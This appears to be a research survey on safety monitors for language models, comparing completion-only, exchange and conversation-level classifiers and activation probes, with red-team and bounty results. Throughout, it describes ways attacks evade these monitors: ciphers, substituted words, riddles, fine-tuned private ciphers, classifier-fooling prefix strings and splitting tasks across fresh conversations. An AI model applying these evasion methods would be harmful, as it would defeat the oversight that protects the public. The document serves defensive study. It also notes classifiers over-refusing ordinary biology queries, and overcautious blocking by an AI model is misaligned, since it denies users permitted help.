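The researchers choose both the model and the definition of harm in the proof, so it does not show that filters fail on familiar kinds of harm. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. Harm is often easy to recognize in instructions for a known poison, since a person has to be able to follow them. The theorem is more relevant to plans whose consequences take a long time to appear, or to answers that a user can spend a week decoding but a filter has to judge in a second.

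### Are the models contrived?

The proof by Ball and colleagues uses a model that searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and obeys what it finds. No ordinary developer sets out to build such a model, and Ball and colleagues concede that it may be contrived. They reply in the 2026 version that a filter imposed by an outsider who cannot inspect the model has to work for every model, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator overseeing a company it does not trust, but a weaker one for a provider that needs a filter only for a model it trained itself.

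Marinov and Fitzgerald, whose lecturer was Greg Gluch, a co-author of the paper, write that the theorem does not show that any particular deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's headline, that AI protections "will always have holes", is therefore too strong.

The researchers also point to cryptography, where weaknesses that seemed artificial have later led to real thefts. In 2016, for example, attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain. This precedent is a reason to take the result seriously, but it is little help in estimating how likely this weakness is to appear.

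Experiments offer more direct support. Ball and colleagues ran 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small filters. Llama Guard 2 let 34% through, and ShieldGemma let 79% through. When the researchers encoded the prompts with each of five simple methods, the share that got through ranged from 66% to 88% for Llama Guard 2 and from 78% to 92% for ShieldGemma. Quanta Magazine reports that in a follow-up study, encoded requests also passed the filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and the models decoded and answered them.

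These results confirm that commercial models will decode prompts that their filters do not. But the encoded prompts looked strange, so a provider could train a filter to flag them. That would not work against the prompts in the theorem, which look ordinary, but the experiments did not show an honestly trained model responding to such a prompt.

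## Monitors that read only the completion, and encoded outputs

A completion monitor reads only the model's reply. Many wait until the reply is finished, which is too late if the user has been reading it as it was generated. The output classifier in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* instead estimates, after every token, how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar classifier that labels each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial.

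A monitor can also fail because of the software around the classifier. During Anthropic's red-teaming, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to depend on a fault that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised a flag.

The hard part is deciding when to stop a reply, because harmful and harmless replies can begin with the same words. The monitor that Lenin and colleagues built takes the prompt as context but scores only the reply. For training, they marked the character at which each harmful reply turns harmful and labelled everything before it safe. The monitor stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two consecutive tokens each score at least 0.70. They rejected rules that wait for a long run of high scores because those rules cannot stop a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Most test sets contain so few answers this short that missing them would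 barely change a monitor's average score.

In long technical conversations, single high scores cause false alarms because a biologist's ordinary work often involves toxins and pathogens. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to call an exchange harmful only when eight overlapping 16-token stretches supported that verdict. At a false positive rate of 1%, its recall was about 36% higher, in relative terms, than that of strong earlier streaming probes. The exchanges in their chemical and biological tests averaged about 3,000 tokens. The change made little difference on general test sets, where exchanges averaged about 300 tokens. So the best stopping rule depends on the length of the harmful replies, which a provider has to guess in advance.

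### Judging what the model delivered

A completion monitor judges what the user received, so it can pass a refusal and flag a dangerous answer to an innocent question. The user's story doesn't directly affect the monitor. The grandmother story may persuade the model to give napalm instructions, but they still have to appear in the reply.

*Constitutional Classifiers* measured how much an output classifier adds, using a sample of queries from Anthropic's red-teaming programme. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier missed. These prototypes used very strict thresholds, though, and refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

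A monitor that reads only the reply also never receives text that an attacker adds to the prompt to mislead a classifier. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested an automated attack that places a machine-made string of text in front of a question. With 25 harmful biology prompts, between 92% and 100% of the attempts got past Anthropic's exchange classifier on three Claude models. The researchers suspect that the string misleads the classifier while the model ignores it and answers the question. They did not test an output-only monitor, but Cunningham and colleagues note that an output-only classifier could run alongside an exchange classifier as a further layer.

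### Answers that depend on the question

Suppose a user describes two mixtures of cleaning products and asks whether either would give off a deadly gas. The model replies, "Yes, the second one." Another user asks whether either of two trains stops in Leeds and gets the same reply. A monitor that reads only the completion has to give both replies the same score, and since innocent users get this reply far more often, it has to let both through. A reply that gives only a temperature or one corrected line of code can have the same problem.

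A user can exploit this by asking only questions with short answers. That limits what they can learn, because they have to supply the options themselves. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe an extreme version that would work even if the monitor permitted only two replies. The model turns its answer into ones and zeros, and in each new session it reports one digit by choosing between the two replies. At eight digits per character, a 3,000-character page would take 24,000 sessions, and the model would have to compose exactly the same page in every session. The completions would look harmless, but that many sessions would make the account's history look very strange.

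### Where the key is

A far more practical approach is output obfuscation, or having the model write its answer in code, metaphor or substituted words. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that red-teamers got models to call chemical reagents "food flavorings" and describe harmful processes through riddles.

To disguise a reply, the model needs an encoding rule, or key, and the user needs a way to reverse it. Which monitors can decode the reply depends mainly on where the model got the key.

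| Where the key is | Example | What a monitor needs in order to decode the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge | Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as text | The completion |
| The prompt | A private list of substituted words | The exchange, or the whole conversation if the list came in an earlier message |
| An earlier session | A word list in the model's saved notes | The account history, or the notes themselves |
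| The model's weights | A cipher that the user taught the model by fine-tuning | The fine-tuning data or access to the model |

Cunningham and colleagues point out that many disguised outputs, including those in base64, can be understood without the prompt. If a completion monitor misses these, the evidence was in the text it read. The provider can fix this with better training, or by running a program that decodes standard formats before the monitor reads the completion.

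When the key is in the prompt, the completion may still contain some evidence. Swapping the names of the ingredients leaves the quantities, temperatures and safety precautions in place, and a fume hood is an unusual requirement in a recipe for food flavouring. But a thorough disguise can remove these clues too. To address this gap before it adopted an exchange classifier, Anthropic trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication.

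Public-key encryption is an exception, because the prompt is not enough to decode the reply. The user sends a key that can only encrypt messages and keeps the key that decrypts them. A monitor that reads both the prompt and the reply could detect that the user asked for encryption, which is suspicious in itself, but could not read what the model encrypted. In practice, the model would probably use a code tool to encrypt the text. It would have to pass the unencrypted text to the tool, and a monitor of tool calls could read it there.

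A model can use a key from an earlier session only if something preserved it, such as a memory feature or a file an agent saved. To use the key, the model needs the saved text back in its context. A monitor that receives everything the model receives can therefore decode the reply, but one that receives only the user's latest message and the completion cannot.

Fine-tuning is the hardest case for a monitor that reads text. A customer can train the model on examples that teach it a cipher, and the model can then use the cipher without any mention of it in the traffic. Even a complete record of the account's conversations might not contain the key.

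### If the user may hold any key

Glukhov and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a completion monitor has only two consistent policies, permitting every reply or permitting none (Theorem 2). A model with only four possible replies illustrates the theorem. Three of the replies are "Water the roses", "Feed the cat" and "Call the plumber", and the fourth states the fatal dose of a drug. The provider wants to permit the first three and block the fourth.

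The proof starts from the claim that an encoded copy of a harmful reply is just as harmful as the original if the recipient can decode it. Glukhov and colleagues call this invariance. It makes sense for instructions, since an encoded recipe for a poison is no safer if the reader has the key.

They also assume that the model can apply without mistakes any invertible translation the user gives it. A translation is invertible if no two replies have the same code, so the user can always recover the original. With four replies, there are 24 such translations.

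The last assumption is that the user may hold any of these translations, and the monitor doesn't know which. One of them swaps "Feed the cat" with the dose and leaves the other two replies alone, so a model using it would write "Feed the cat" to convey the dose. If the user holds this translation, invariance requires the monitor to block "Feed the cat". Other translations use "Water the roses" or "Call the plumber" for the dose. Each of the four replies stands for the dose in six of the 24 translations.

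Any of the four replies might mean the dose, so the monitor has to block them all. It could permit them all only if the provider considered none of them harmful. The same argument applies to all texts up to any fixed length, because if one text is harmful and another is permitted, some translation swaps them.

### How realistic the premises are

The theorem concerns what a reply might mean, whereas a monitor normally has to judge what it probably means. If one user in a million has secretly arranged for "Feed the cat" to mean something harmful, the phrase is still almost always about a cat, and a monitor that permits it is almost always right. The theorem rules out a guarantee that no harmful reply gets through, but few providers offer one. It does not limit recall at a given false positive rate.

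Real users also can't store an arbitrary translation table. Even for strings of only ten letters, a table that paired them off at random would need about 141 trillion rows. People use short rules instead, such as replacing each letter with another. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers often don't know which replies a monitor permits, and so would have to choose a rule without that knowledge. A simple letter cipher turns English into gibberish, which a monitor can flag without decoding it. But flagging gibberish also causes false alarms for programmers and others with good reasons to handle unreadable text.

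Some encoding rules produce innocent-looking text, but the text tends to be long or imprecise. One cipher from the research literature hides each word of a message in its own line of verse. With six-word lines, a 500-word answer would become a poem of about 3,000 words. Metaphors are shorter, but the reader may be unable to recover exact quantities from them.

The assumption about accuracy has become more realistic since 2023. At the time, Glukhov and colleagues conceded that models made mistakes even in arithmetic, but they expected code tools to solve the problem. Newer models can also handle more ciphers unaided. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three Claude models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode four ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

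The premise that fails most often is that the monitor lacks the key. Unless the model learned the key through fine-tuning, it usually got it from text the provider already has. Glukhov and colleagues say that Theorem 2 does not apply to monitors that also read the user's input, and that they did not consider monitors of a model's internal representations. Their result is a strong argument against relying on the completion alone, but it has much less bearing on monitoring in general.

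They also consider restricting the model to replies from a pre-approved list. This would prevent unexpected replies, but the model would be little more than a lookup table, and a patient user could still extract an answer one digit at a time.

### What disguise costs the attacker

The two disguised attacks that Cunningham and colleagues tested cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The more damaging attack therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about half.

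The gap between the two scores suggests that attackers can find disguises that reduce the model's accuracy less. If every disguise did as much damage as the worse of these two, a provider could worry less about disguised replies, because they would often be wrong and an amateur trying to make a weapon could not tell which steps to trust. Neither attack used a disguise that depended on the prompt, such as the "food flavorings" substitution. That kind may well reduce accuracy less, since the model can go on writing normal sentences.

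Zhu and colleagues have since measured the cost on stronger models. They tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on harmless science questions. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers. For each one, the researchers tried ten ways of putting the question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. These are the results on GPQA Diamond:

| Model | Score without a jailbreak | Average score under 28 jailbreaks | Share of the score lost |
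|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

With maximum thinking, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 did better than Opus 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Across all five sets of questions, the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. But on a set of multi-step DNA cloning problems, its score fell from 97.0% to 73.2%.

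These figures mostly measure how well a model answers disguised questions. Only eight of the 28 catalogued jailbreaks have the model disguise its answer, and in some versions of the test the model gave its final choice in response to a plain question. Most of the jailbreaks also failed against Anthropic's current classifier. Complex ciphers that did get past it, in 52% to 92% of attempts, still reduced the model's performance by about a third. An attacker who needs a strong cipher therefore still loses some performance, but the loss shrinks as models improve. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on this loss when they argue that a model is safe to release.

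Long tasks are harder to disguise. In a preliminary experiment, researchers had a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training work as an agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks. At first the agent decoded its instructions once and then did everything else in plain English, which a monitor could easily read. The researchers then gave it examples and told it to stay in cipher throughout. Under the five ciphers tested, between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns were in cipher on average, and the rest were readable. Across nine jailbreaks, including four without ciphers, the agent's performance fell by 40% on average. A more skilled attacker might get better results.

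### Ciphers taught by fine-tuning

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) studies attacks in which a customer uses fine-tuning to teach a model a private cipher. The customer first trains the model on harmless text in the cipher, then on harmful answers in the same cipher. A filter on the training data may find nothing wrong, and the finished model can still refuse harmful requests in plain English.

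The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, on seven ciphers. Five replaced letters with other letters or numbers, and two hid words in verse. They then measured how many harmful enciphered messages each of four monitors caught:

| Monitor | Recall on the five letter and number ciphers | Recall on the two verse ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 0% | 0% and 0.2% |
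| A separate frontier model | 100% | 45.8% and 80.7% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 99.7% to 99.9% | 87.4% and 88.5% |
| A probe on the fine-tuned model | 96.8% to 100% | 100% and 99.3% |

The frontier model's perfect scores don't show that it can tell harmful enciphered messages from harmless ones. All the enciphered test messages were harmful, so a monitor that flagged every cipher would have scored 100%, and the researchers had told the frontier model to reject encrypted messages. It caught every message that looked scrambled but missed many that looked like poetry. A provider whose customers have legitimate uses for encoded text could not simply give its monitor the same instruction.

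The fine-tuned model can decode the verse, but the attacker's training could also teach it to approve harmful messages. Youstra and colleagues therefore treat it as an untrusted monitor.

The probe's recall was between 96.8% and 99.5% even on the three ciphers that the researchers had kept out of its training. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, and adding one family of ciphers to its training improved it sharply. The researchers take this as a sign that the probe learned to recognize harm whatever the cipher. It might instead have learned to treat ciphers themselves as suspicious, and a test without harmless enciphered messages cannot distinguish these two explanations.

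Youstra and colleagues tried two stronger ciphers, including a simple version of RSA, but left them out of the benchmark because the model could not learn to write harmful answers in them. They expect future models to learn harder ciphers. They also found that the gap between a model's reasoning in plain text and in cipher shrinks as models get larger.

Some hidden messages look like ordinary replies. Youstra and colleagues cite work by Xander Davies and others in which a fine-tuned model refuses harmful multiple-choice questions, but the wording of each refusal indicates the correct answer. A monitor that reads these replies finds only polite refusals. The researchers neither trained nor tested the probes on this kind of attack.

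### Probes and unreadable text

A probe reads the model's activations, so it may be able to detect harm in text that no outside reader can decode. He et al. tested this with five ciphers on Llama 3.1 8B. They first trained a probe on the original model. On enciphered messages, its AUC was only about 0.60, close to guessing. The model could not read the ciphers, so its activations contained little information about what the messages meant.

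The researchers then fine-tuned the model to read the ciphers and attached the same probe without retraining it. The probe's AUC on enciphered text rose to as much as 0.989, compared with 0.999 on plain text. Only the model had changed, so the improvement must have come from the fine-tuning. This is better evidence that a probe can respond to the meaning of an enciphered message than Youstra and colleagues' test was. It also makes the earlier failure less worrying, because a model can't carry out a request it can't read. However, AUC doesn't measure how much harm the probe would catch at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

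The two experiments had different results on whether a probe needs to train on ciphers. This may be because they used different metrics. Youstra and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed threshold, which falls if fine-tuning shifts all of a probe's scores up or down. Such a shift would not affect AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores. The probes were also different: Youstra and colleagues' used one layer of the model at the last token, while He and colleagues' combined many layers and scored every token.

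*NeuroFilter* (2026) reports a small test of the situation that Glukhov and colleagues describe. An AI agent held a patient's records and answered questions from an insurance agent, who was entitled to only some of the information. The researchers told the model, Qwen 2.5 32B, to shift the letters of its replies along the alphabet, so that a filter reading the replies for meaning would fail. Their probe still separated malicious prompts from innocent ones with high accuracy, though with slightly less confidence than before. Encoding the reply does not hide the request from a monitor like this one, because it works on the model's activations as the model reads the plain-language prompt.

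However, probes can become less accurate when the model changes. *NeuroFilter* trained probes on Qwen 2.5 7B and applied them to a version further trained to follow instructions. Probes for some later layers remained accurate, but those for most layers got worse. Retraining probes takes little compute, and the paper recommends doing it after fine-tuning.

Neither He and colleagues nor Youstra and colleagues tested attackers who knew about the probe and tried to defeat it. He and colleagues suggest that such an attacker could pad a harmful text with harmless material, or word it so that the probe's scores stay low throughout. A customer who can fine-tune the model could also train it until its activations no longer reveal the harm.

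## Monitors that read a prompt and its completion together

A prompt monitor and a completion monitor running side by side catch openly harmful requests and answers, but they can miss exchanges in which each half looks innocent on its own. Anthropic has compared such a pair with a single monitor that reads both halves.

### Two classifiers side by side

*Constitutional Classifiers* takes its name from a "constitution", a written list of what to block and allow. For chemical weapons, for example, the list allows explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids helping to scale up production of restricted ones. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote requests for the items on the list, and both harmful and harmless answers. The researchers had these examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained an input classifier and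 an output classifier on the results. To cover a new kind of harm, Anthropic can add it to the list and generate more examples.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, defined as a single method that would get Claude to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,700 hours trying to jailbreak a prototype. An automated grader accepted an answer if its score for detail was at least half that of an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. In many of the best reports, participants got their points by exploiting the grader. Some reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others had the model write so much that it touched on enough of the grader's topics.

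The researchers concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and an amateur who cannot check the answers needs good help with nearly all of them. They give the example of a 50-step process. With an unguarded model, they assume a 95% chance of success at each step, so the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With the classifiers, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half the detail on the other 40%, where the chance of success drops to 50%. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing is 0.77⁵⁰, or about 1 in 470,000. This estimate is rough because, as the researchers acknowledge, someone who fails at a step can often ask again.

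It is hard to say how much each classifier would achieve alone, because the test in which attack success fell from 14% to 2% and then to 0.5% added the output classifier to a system that already had the input classifier. A separate experiment scored each classifier on attacks with disguises absent from the training data, and the output classifier did better on these than on familiar attacks. The researchers suggest this happened because a disguise new to the input classifier may still lead to an ordinary harmful answer, and because the unfamiliar attacks more often damaged the model's writing, which made its replies look suspicious.

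An output classifier can also block a response too late. The two classifiers together blocked 96.7% of 10,000 attacks, but in 117 cases the text streamed before the block was already harmful. Counting those cases as failures raises the failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

The prototype refused far too much ordinary traffic, so Anthropic trained a more practical version on smaller models. Anthropic reports that this version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 conversations, was too small to be statistically significant.

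In February 2025 Anthropic opened this kind of system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged to be universal. The most successful strategies included using ciphers to get past the output classifier and replacing a nerve agent's name with a harmless word. Participants had an easier task than a real attacker would, because a grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

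### One classifier for both halves

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which works as follows:

1. The classifier reads the prompt alone. If the score is above the threshold, the model never starts its reply.
2. Otherwise, the model begins to write, and the system sends its tokens to the classifier in batches.
3. After each batch, the classifier scores the prompt and everything written so far as one text.
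4. The system cuts off the reply at the first score above the threshold.

Rereading the prompt for each batch would take a great deal of compute. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's chatbot, which *Constitutional Classifiers* used to estimate compute, the average prompt had about 19,300 tokens and the average reply about 600. The exchange classifier avoids most of this computation by storing its calculations for text it has already read, so each new batch adds little.

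A monitor that reads a prompt and its completion may also see earlier parts of the conversation, because a chatbot normally receives the earlier messages again with each new one. Cunningham and colleagues describe their classifier as judging each piece of a reply in its "full conversational context". Their tests focused on getting harmful answers past the classifier and did not measure how well it follows a long conversation.

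Their example of a substituted word is a riddle in which "winter's breath" stands for hydrochloric acid. The model's reply describes how to capture winter's breath, so a monitor that reads only the reply has little reason to flag it. The clues that identify the acid are in the prompt, so a monitor that reads both can solve the riddle, as the model did, and judge the reply by what it means. It does not always need to solve the riddle, because a prompt that sets up a private vocabulary is itself a reason to suspect the reply.

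Reading the prompt and reply together helps in a different way with reconstruction attacks, because the model's reply often assembles pieces of the request that a monitor missed in the prompt. In the researchers' example, the model restates the hidden question with brackets between the letters. Anthropic had trained the input classifier to recognize such ciphers in prompts, and used it as the exchange classifier without further training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from applying that training to the reply. An output-only classifier with the same training might have caught some of these attacks too.

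### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs in a bounty programme with eight questions about weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of the questions with half the detail an unguarded model would give. Red-teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. Four of the 13 attacks worked on all eight questions, and the red-teamers who developed them reported spending an average of 27 hours. One of the two attacks on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, after 100 hours.

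These numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, for an expected total of about 3.7. The probabilities of finding none, one or two there are 1.5%, 7.1% and 16.3%, which add up to about 25%. So even if the exchange classifier were no harder to break, about one in four such comparisons would favour it at least this much. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, and one skilled red-teamer may find several related attacks.

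The exchange classifier and the separate classifiers hardly differ in how often attacks worked on all eight questions. There were four such attacks in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers. At that rate, 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier would produce 1.3, and they produced one. The 100-hour figure also comes from a single person's report. A later system went 30 hours before its first high-risk vulnerability was found, which the researchers call the longest such time for any of their systems, so the other attack on the exchange classifier must have taken less than 30 hours.

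The two designs also guarded different models. The exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4, while the separate classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, because earlier work had found that the classifiers determine most of a system's resistance. The difference in classifier size is a more serious problem for the comparison. Both designs used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to check prompts, but the separate output classifier was a smaller model. The exchange design therefore checked replies with a more capable model that could also see the prompt. Testing the same model on replies with and without the prompt would have separated the two effects.

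The refusal rates support the new design more clearly. The researchers set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but in their first week on live traffic, the exchange classifier refused 0.038% of queries and the separate classifiers refused 0.073%. So the exchange classifier did not get its lower vulnerability rate by refusing more. This result and the theoretical argument that an ideal monitor can only gain from seeing more of the exchange make a real advantage likely, but the experiment leaves its size very uncertain.

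### Removing the extra cost

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair because it used a larger reader. Cunningham and colleagues first reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The small one costs about a third as much to run as the large one. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from switching to a newer, more efficient version of the large classifier, which cut costs threefold by itself.

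The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation because it still read everything. The researchers replaced it with a probe on the guarded model's own activations. They calculate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

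The probe also performed well. The researchers tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had never used in training. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which was better than the small classifier and almost as good as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The test counted an attack as blocked if a flag came at any point in the reply, even if harmful text had already appeared.

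Averaging the scores of the probe and the large classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. Classifiers that read the same text tend to make the same mistakes, and the probe's scores were less closely correlated with those of the text classifiers. The final system judges each exchange that the probe escalates by a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the large classifier. During its month-long trial on live traffic, it flagged exchanges but did not block them.

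| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Cost relative to separate classifiers | Live traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

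The final system costs about 40 times less than the single exchange classifier and nearly 30 times less than the separate classifiers. Anthropic puts its extra cost at about 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4, and says that refusals fell by 87%. The 87% drop is relative to the first version's 0.38%. Relative to the 0.073% that the separate classifiers refused in the later study, the drop is about a third.

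All three newer systems read the prompt and completion together, and they had a combined 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no harder to break than the separate classifiers, the chance of finding so few would be about 4.5%. This is better evidence than the first comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading both together, because the systems also used newer classifiers and the final one added a probe. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the tests for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, gave red-teamers the grading criteria, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered only a few questions.

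No participant in the bounty programme found an attack on the cascade that worked on all eight questions. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Red-teamers then spent about 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Because the experts had succeeded on the cascade where bounty participants failed, this result is better evidence of how the final system holds up against people working for a bounty than against a well-equipped team.

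### Results since January 2026

In a May 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues tested an automated attack that got past the deployed exchange classifier in at least 92% of attempts. It reduced the models' performance on harmless test questions by less than 5%. The next best of the 28 jailbreaks evaded the classifier in 84% of attempts on two of the three models, and reduced their performance by 10% to 14%. The test counted any reply that the classifier let through, which could include refusals by the model, so 92% is not the share of prompts that produced usable instructions. Even so, the result makes Anthropic's January statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak much less reassuring.

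The two-stage design has spread from weapons to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a probe escalates anything related to cybersecurity, and a trained language model then helps decide whether to block it. This resembles OpenAI's two-tier design. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long agent tasks because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

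Three outside groups tested the result. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 100 dual-use questions and none of 100 harmful ones. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws and found no universal jailbreak. The results are encouraging, but 74 hours is a small fraction of the effort behind the earlier studies.

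Fable 5.1 also has a wide safety margin, so some of its resistance comes from blocking harmless work. Such margins can disrupt a lot of legitimate use. In August 2026, Anthropic changed the biology classifiers on Fable 5 to stop them from interrupting people who asked about lab results or symptoms. With this change, the system handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

A classifier also has to be running to catch anything. Anthropic first released models with these biological-weapons safeguards in May 2025, but the classifiers did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The red-team results and false positive rates do not apply to contractor chats from before that date.

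### Harm outside the exchange

Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work on finding and fixing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers divided the job into individually defensive or educational requests, such as explaining a class of flaw or writing a small utility, and never showed Fable 5.1 the target or the overall aim. In attempts where they stated the aim, the classifiers blocked the request.

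Six of the ten attempts produced no working attack. In the other four, the testers needed a second, less capable AI model to supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that such weaker models could have done about as well alone, which would mean Fable 5.1 contributed little. But the exchange classifier did not contribute to that outcome. It let through requests that Anthropic's rules allow, and would do the same again.

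Showing the monitor earlier messages can help when the parts of a harmful plan are in one conversation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which proposes a minimum standard for AI safeguards, recommends that filters consider conversation history because harmful intent may be spread over several messages. But in one of the four successful attempts, the testers used fresh conversations for separate components, so no single conversation contained the whole plan.

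An exchange can also contain everything needed to cause harm without anyone being able to recognize the danger. The sample rules in *Constitutional Classifiers* define forbidden chemistry largely by reference to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. If a model described how to make a new compound whose toxicity was unknown, the reply could contain full instructions without matching anything the rules forbid. Theorem 4 of Ball and colleagues describes an extreme case, in which no efficient filter can work out an answer's consequences even when it also sees the prompt. In the chemistry example, Anthropic could add the compound to its rules and retrain the classifier, but only after someone had found out what the compound does.

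## Monitors that read a whole conversation or a long log

A conversation monitor reads everything in a session so far, and a log monitor reads stored text from many sessions. Both have access to evidence that no single exchange contains, but they have to find it in much more text. In several experiments, a monitor did worse when it had more to read.

### What earlier messages add

A user who wants to break into a machine on the office network might begin by asking how administrators keep inventories, then ask which services they tend to leave unprotected, and only at the end ask for a way in. This is called gradual escalation. In an automated version called Crescendo, an attacking model builds each question on the target's previous answer. If the target refuses, the attacking model deletes that exchange and tries another wording. People also do this by hand. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive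 a Conversation?* (2026) cites a collection of 537 human-written multi-turn jailbreaks.

When a user escalates over several messages and succeeds, the conversation ends in a harmful answer, so a monitor that reads only the final exchange may catch it. Reading the earlier messages lets a monitor flag the escalation sooner and identify what later messages refer to. For example, "Now do the same for the third one" is meaningless without the list. If a user reveals a harmful purpose late in the conversation, a monitor can reinterpret the earlier requests, but the user already has the answers to them.

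For an agent, the earlier text includes information about its surroundings. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) describes 24 cases in which a normally cautious action, such as logging a problem and waiting for an engineer, is harmful because the situation has changed. A pattern-matching rule that read only the action caught none of them, while a language model that also received the current situation caught all 24. The language model was also a more capable monitor, so the extra text may not explain the whole difference.

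Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, ran the same detector in two ways. It scored either each new user message alone or all the user's messages so far, and it flagged a conversation if any score crossed the threshold. The attacks used substituted words and spread their instructions over several messages. With the history, the detector missed 4.2% of attacks instead of 6.3%, and its false positive rate fell from 51% to 22%. About half the innocent conversations used harmful-sounding words for harmless purposes, and the surrounding messages can make those purposes clear. But the researchers had tuned the detector on complete prompts, which a full history resembles more than a single message does, so some of the improvement may come from that resemblance.

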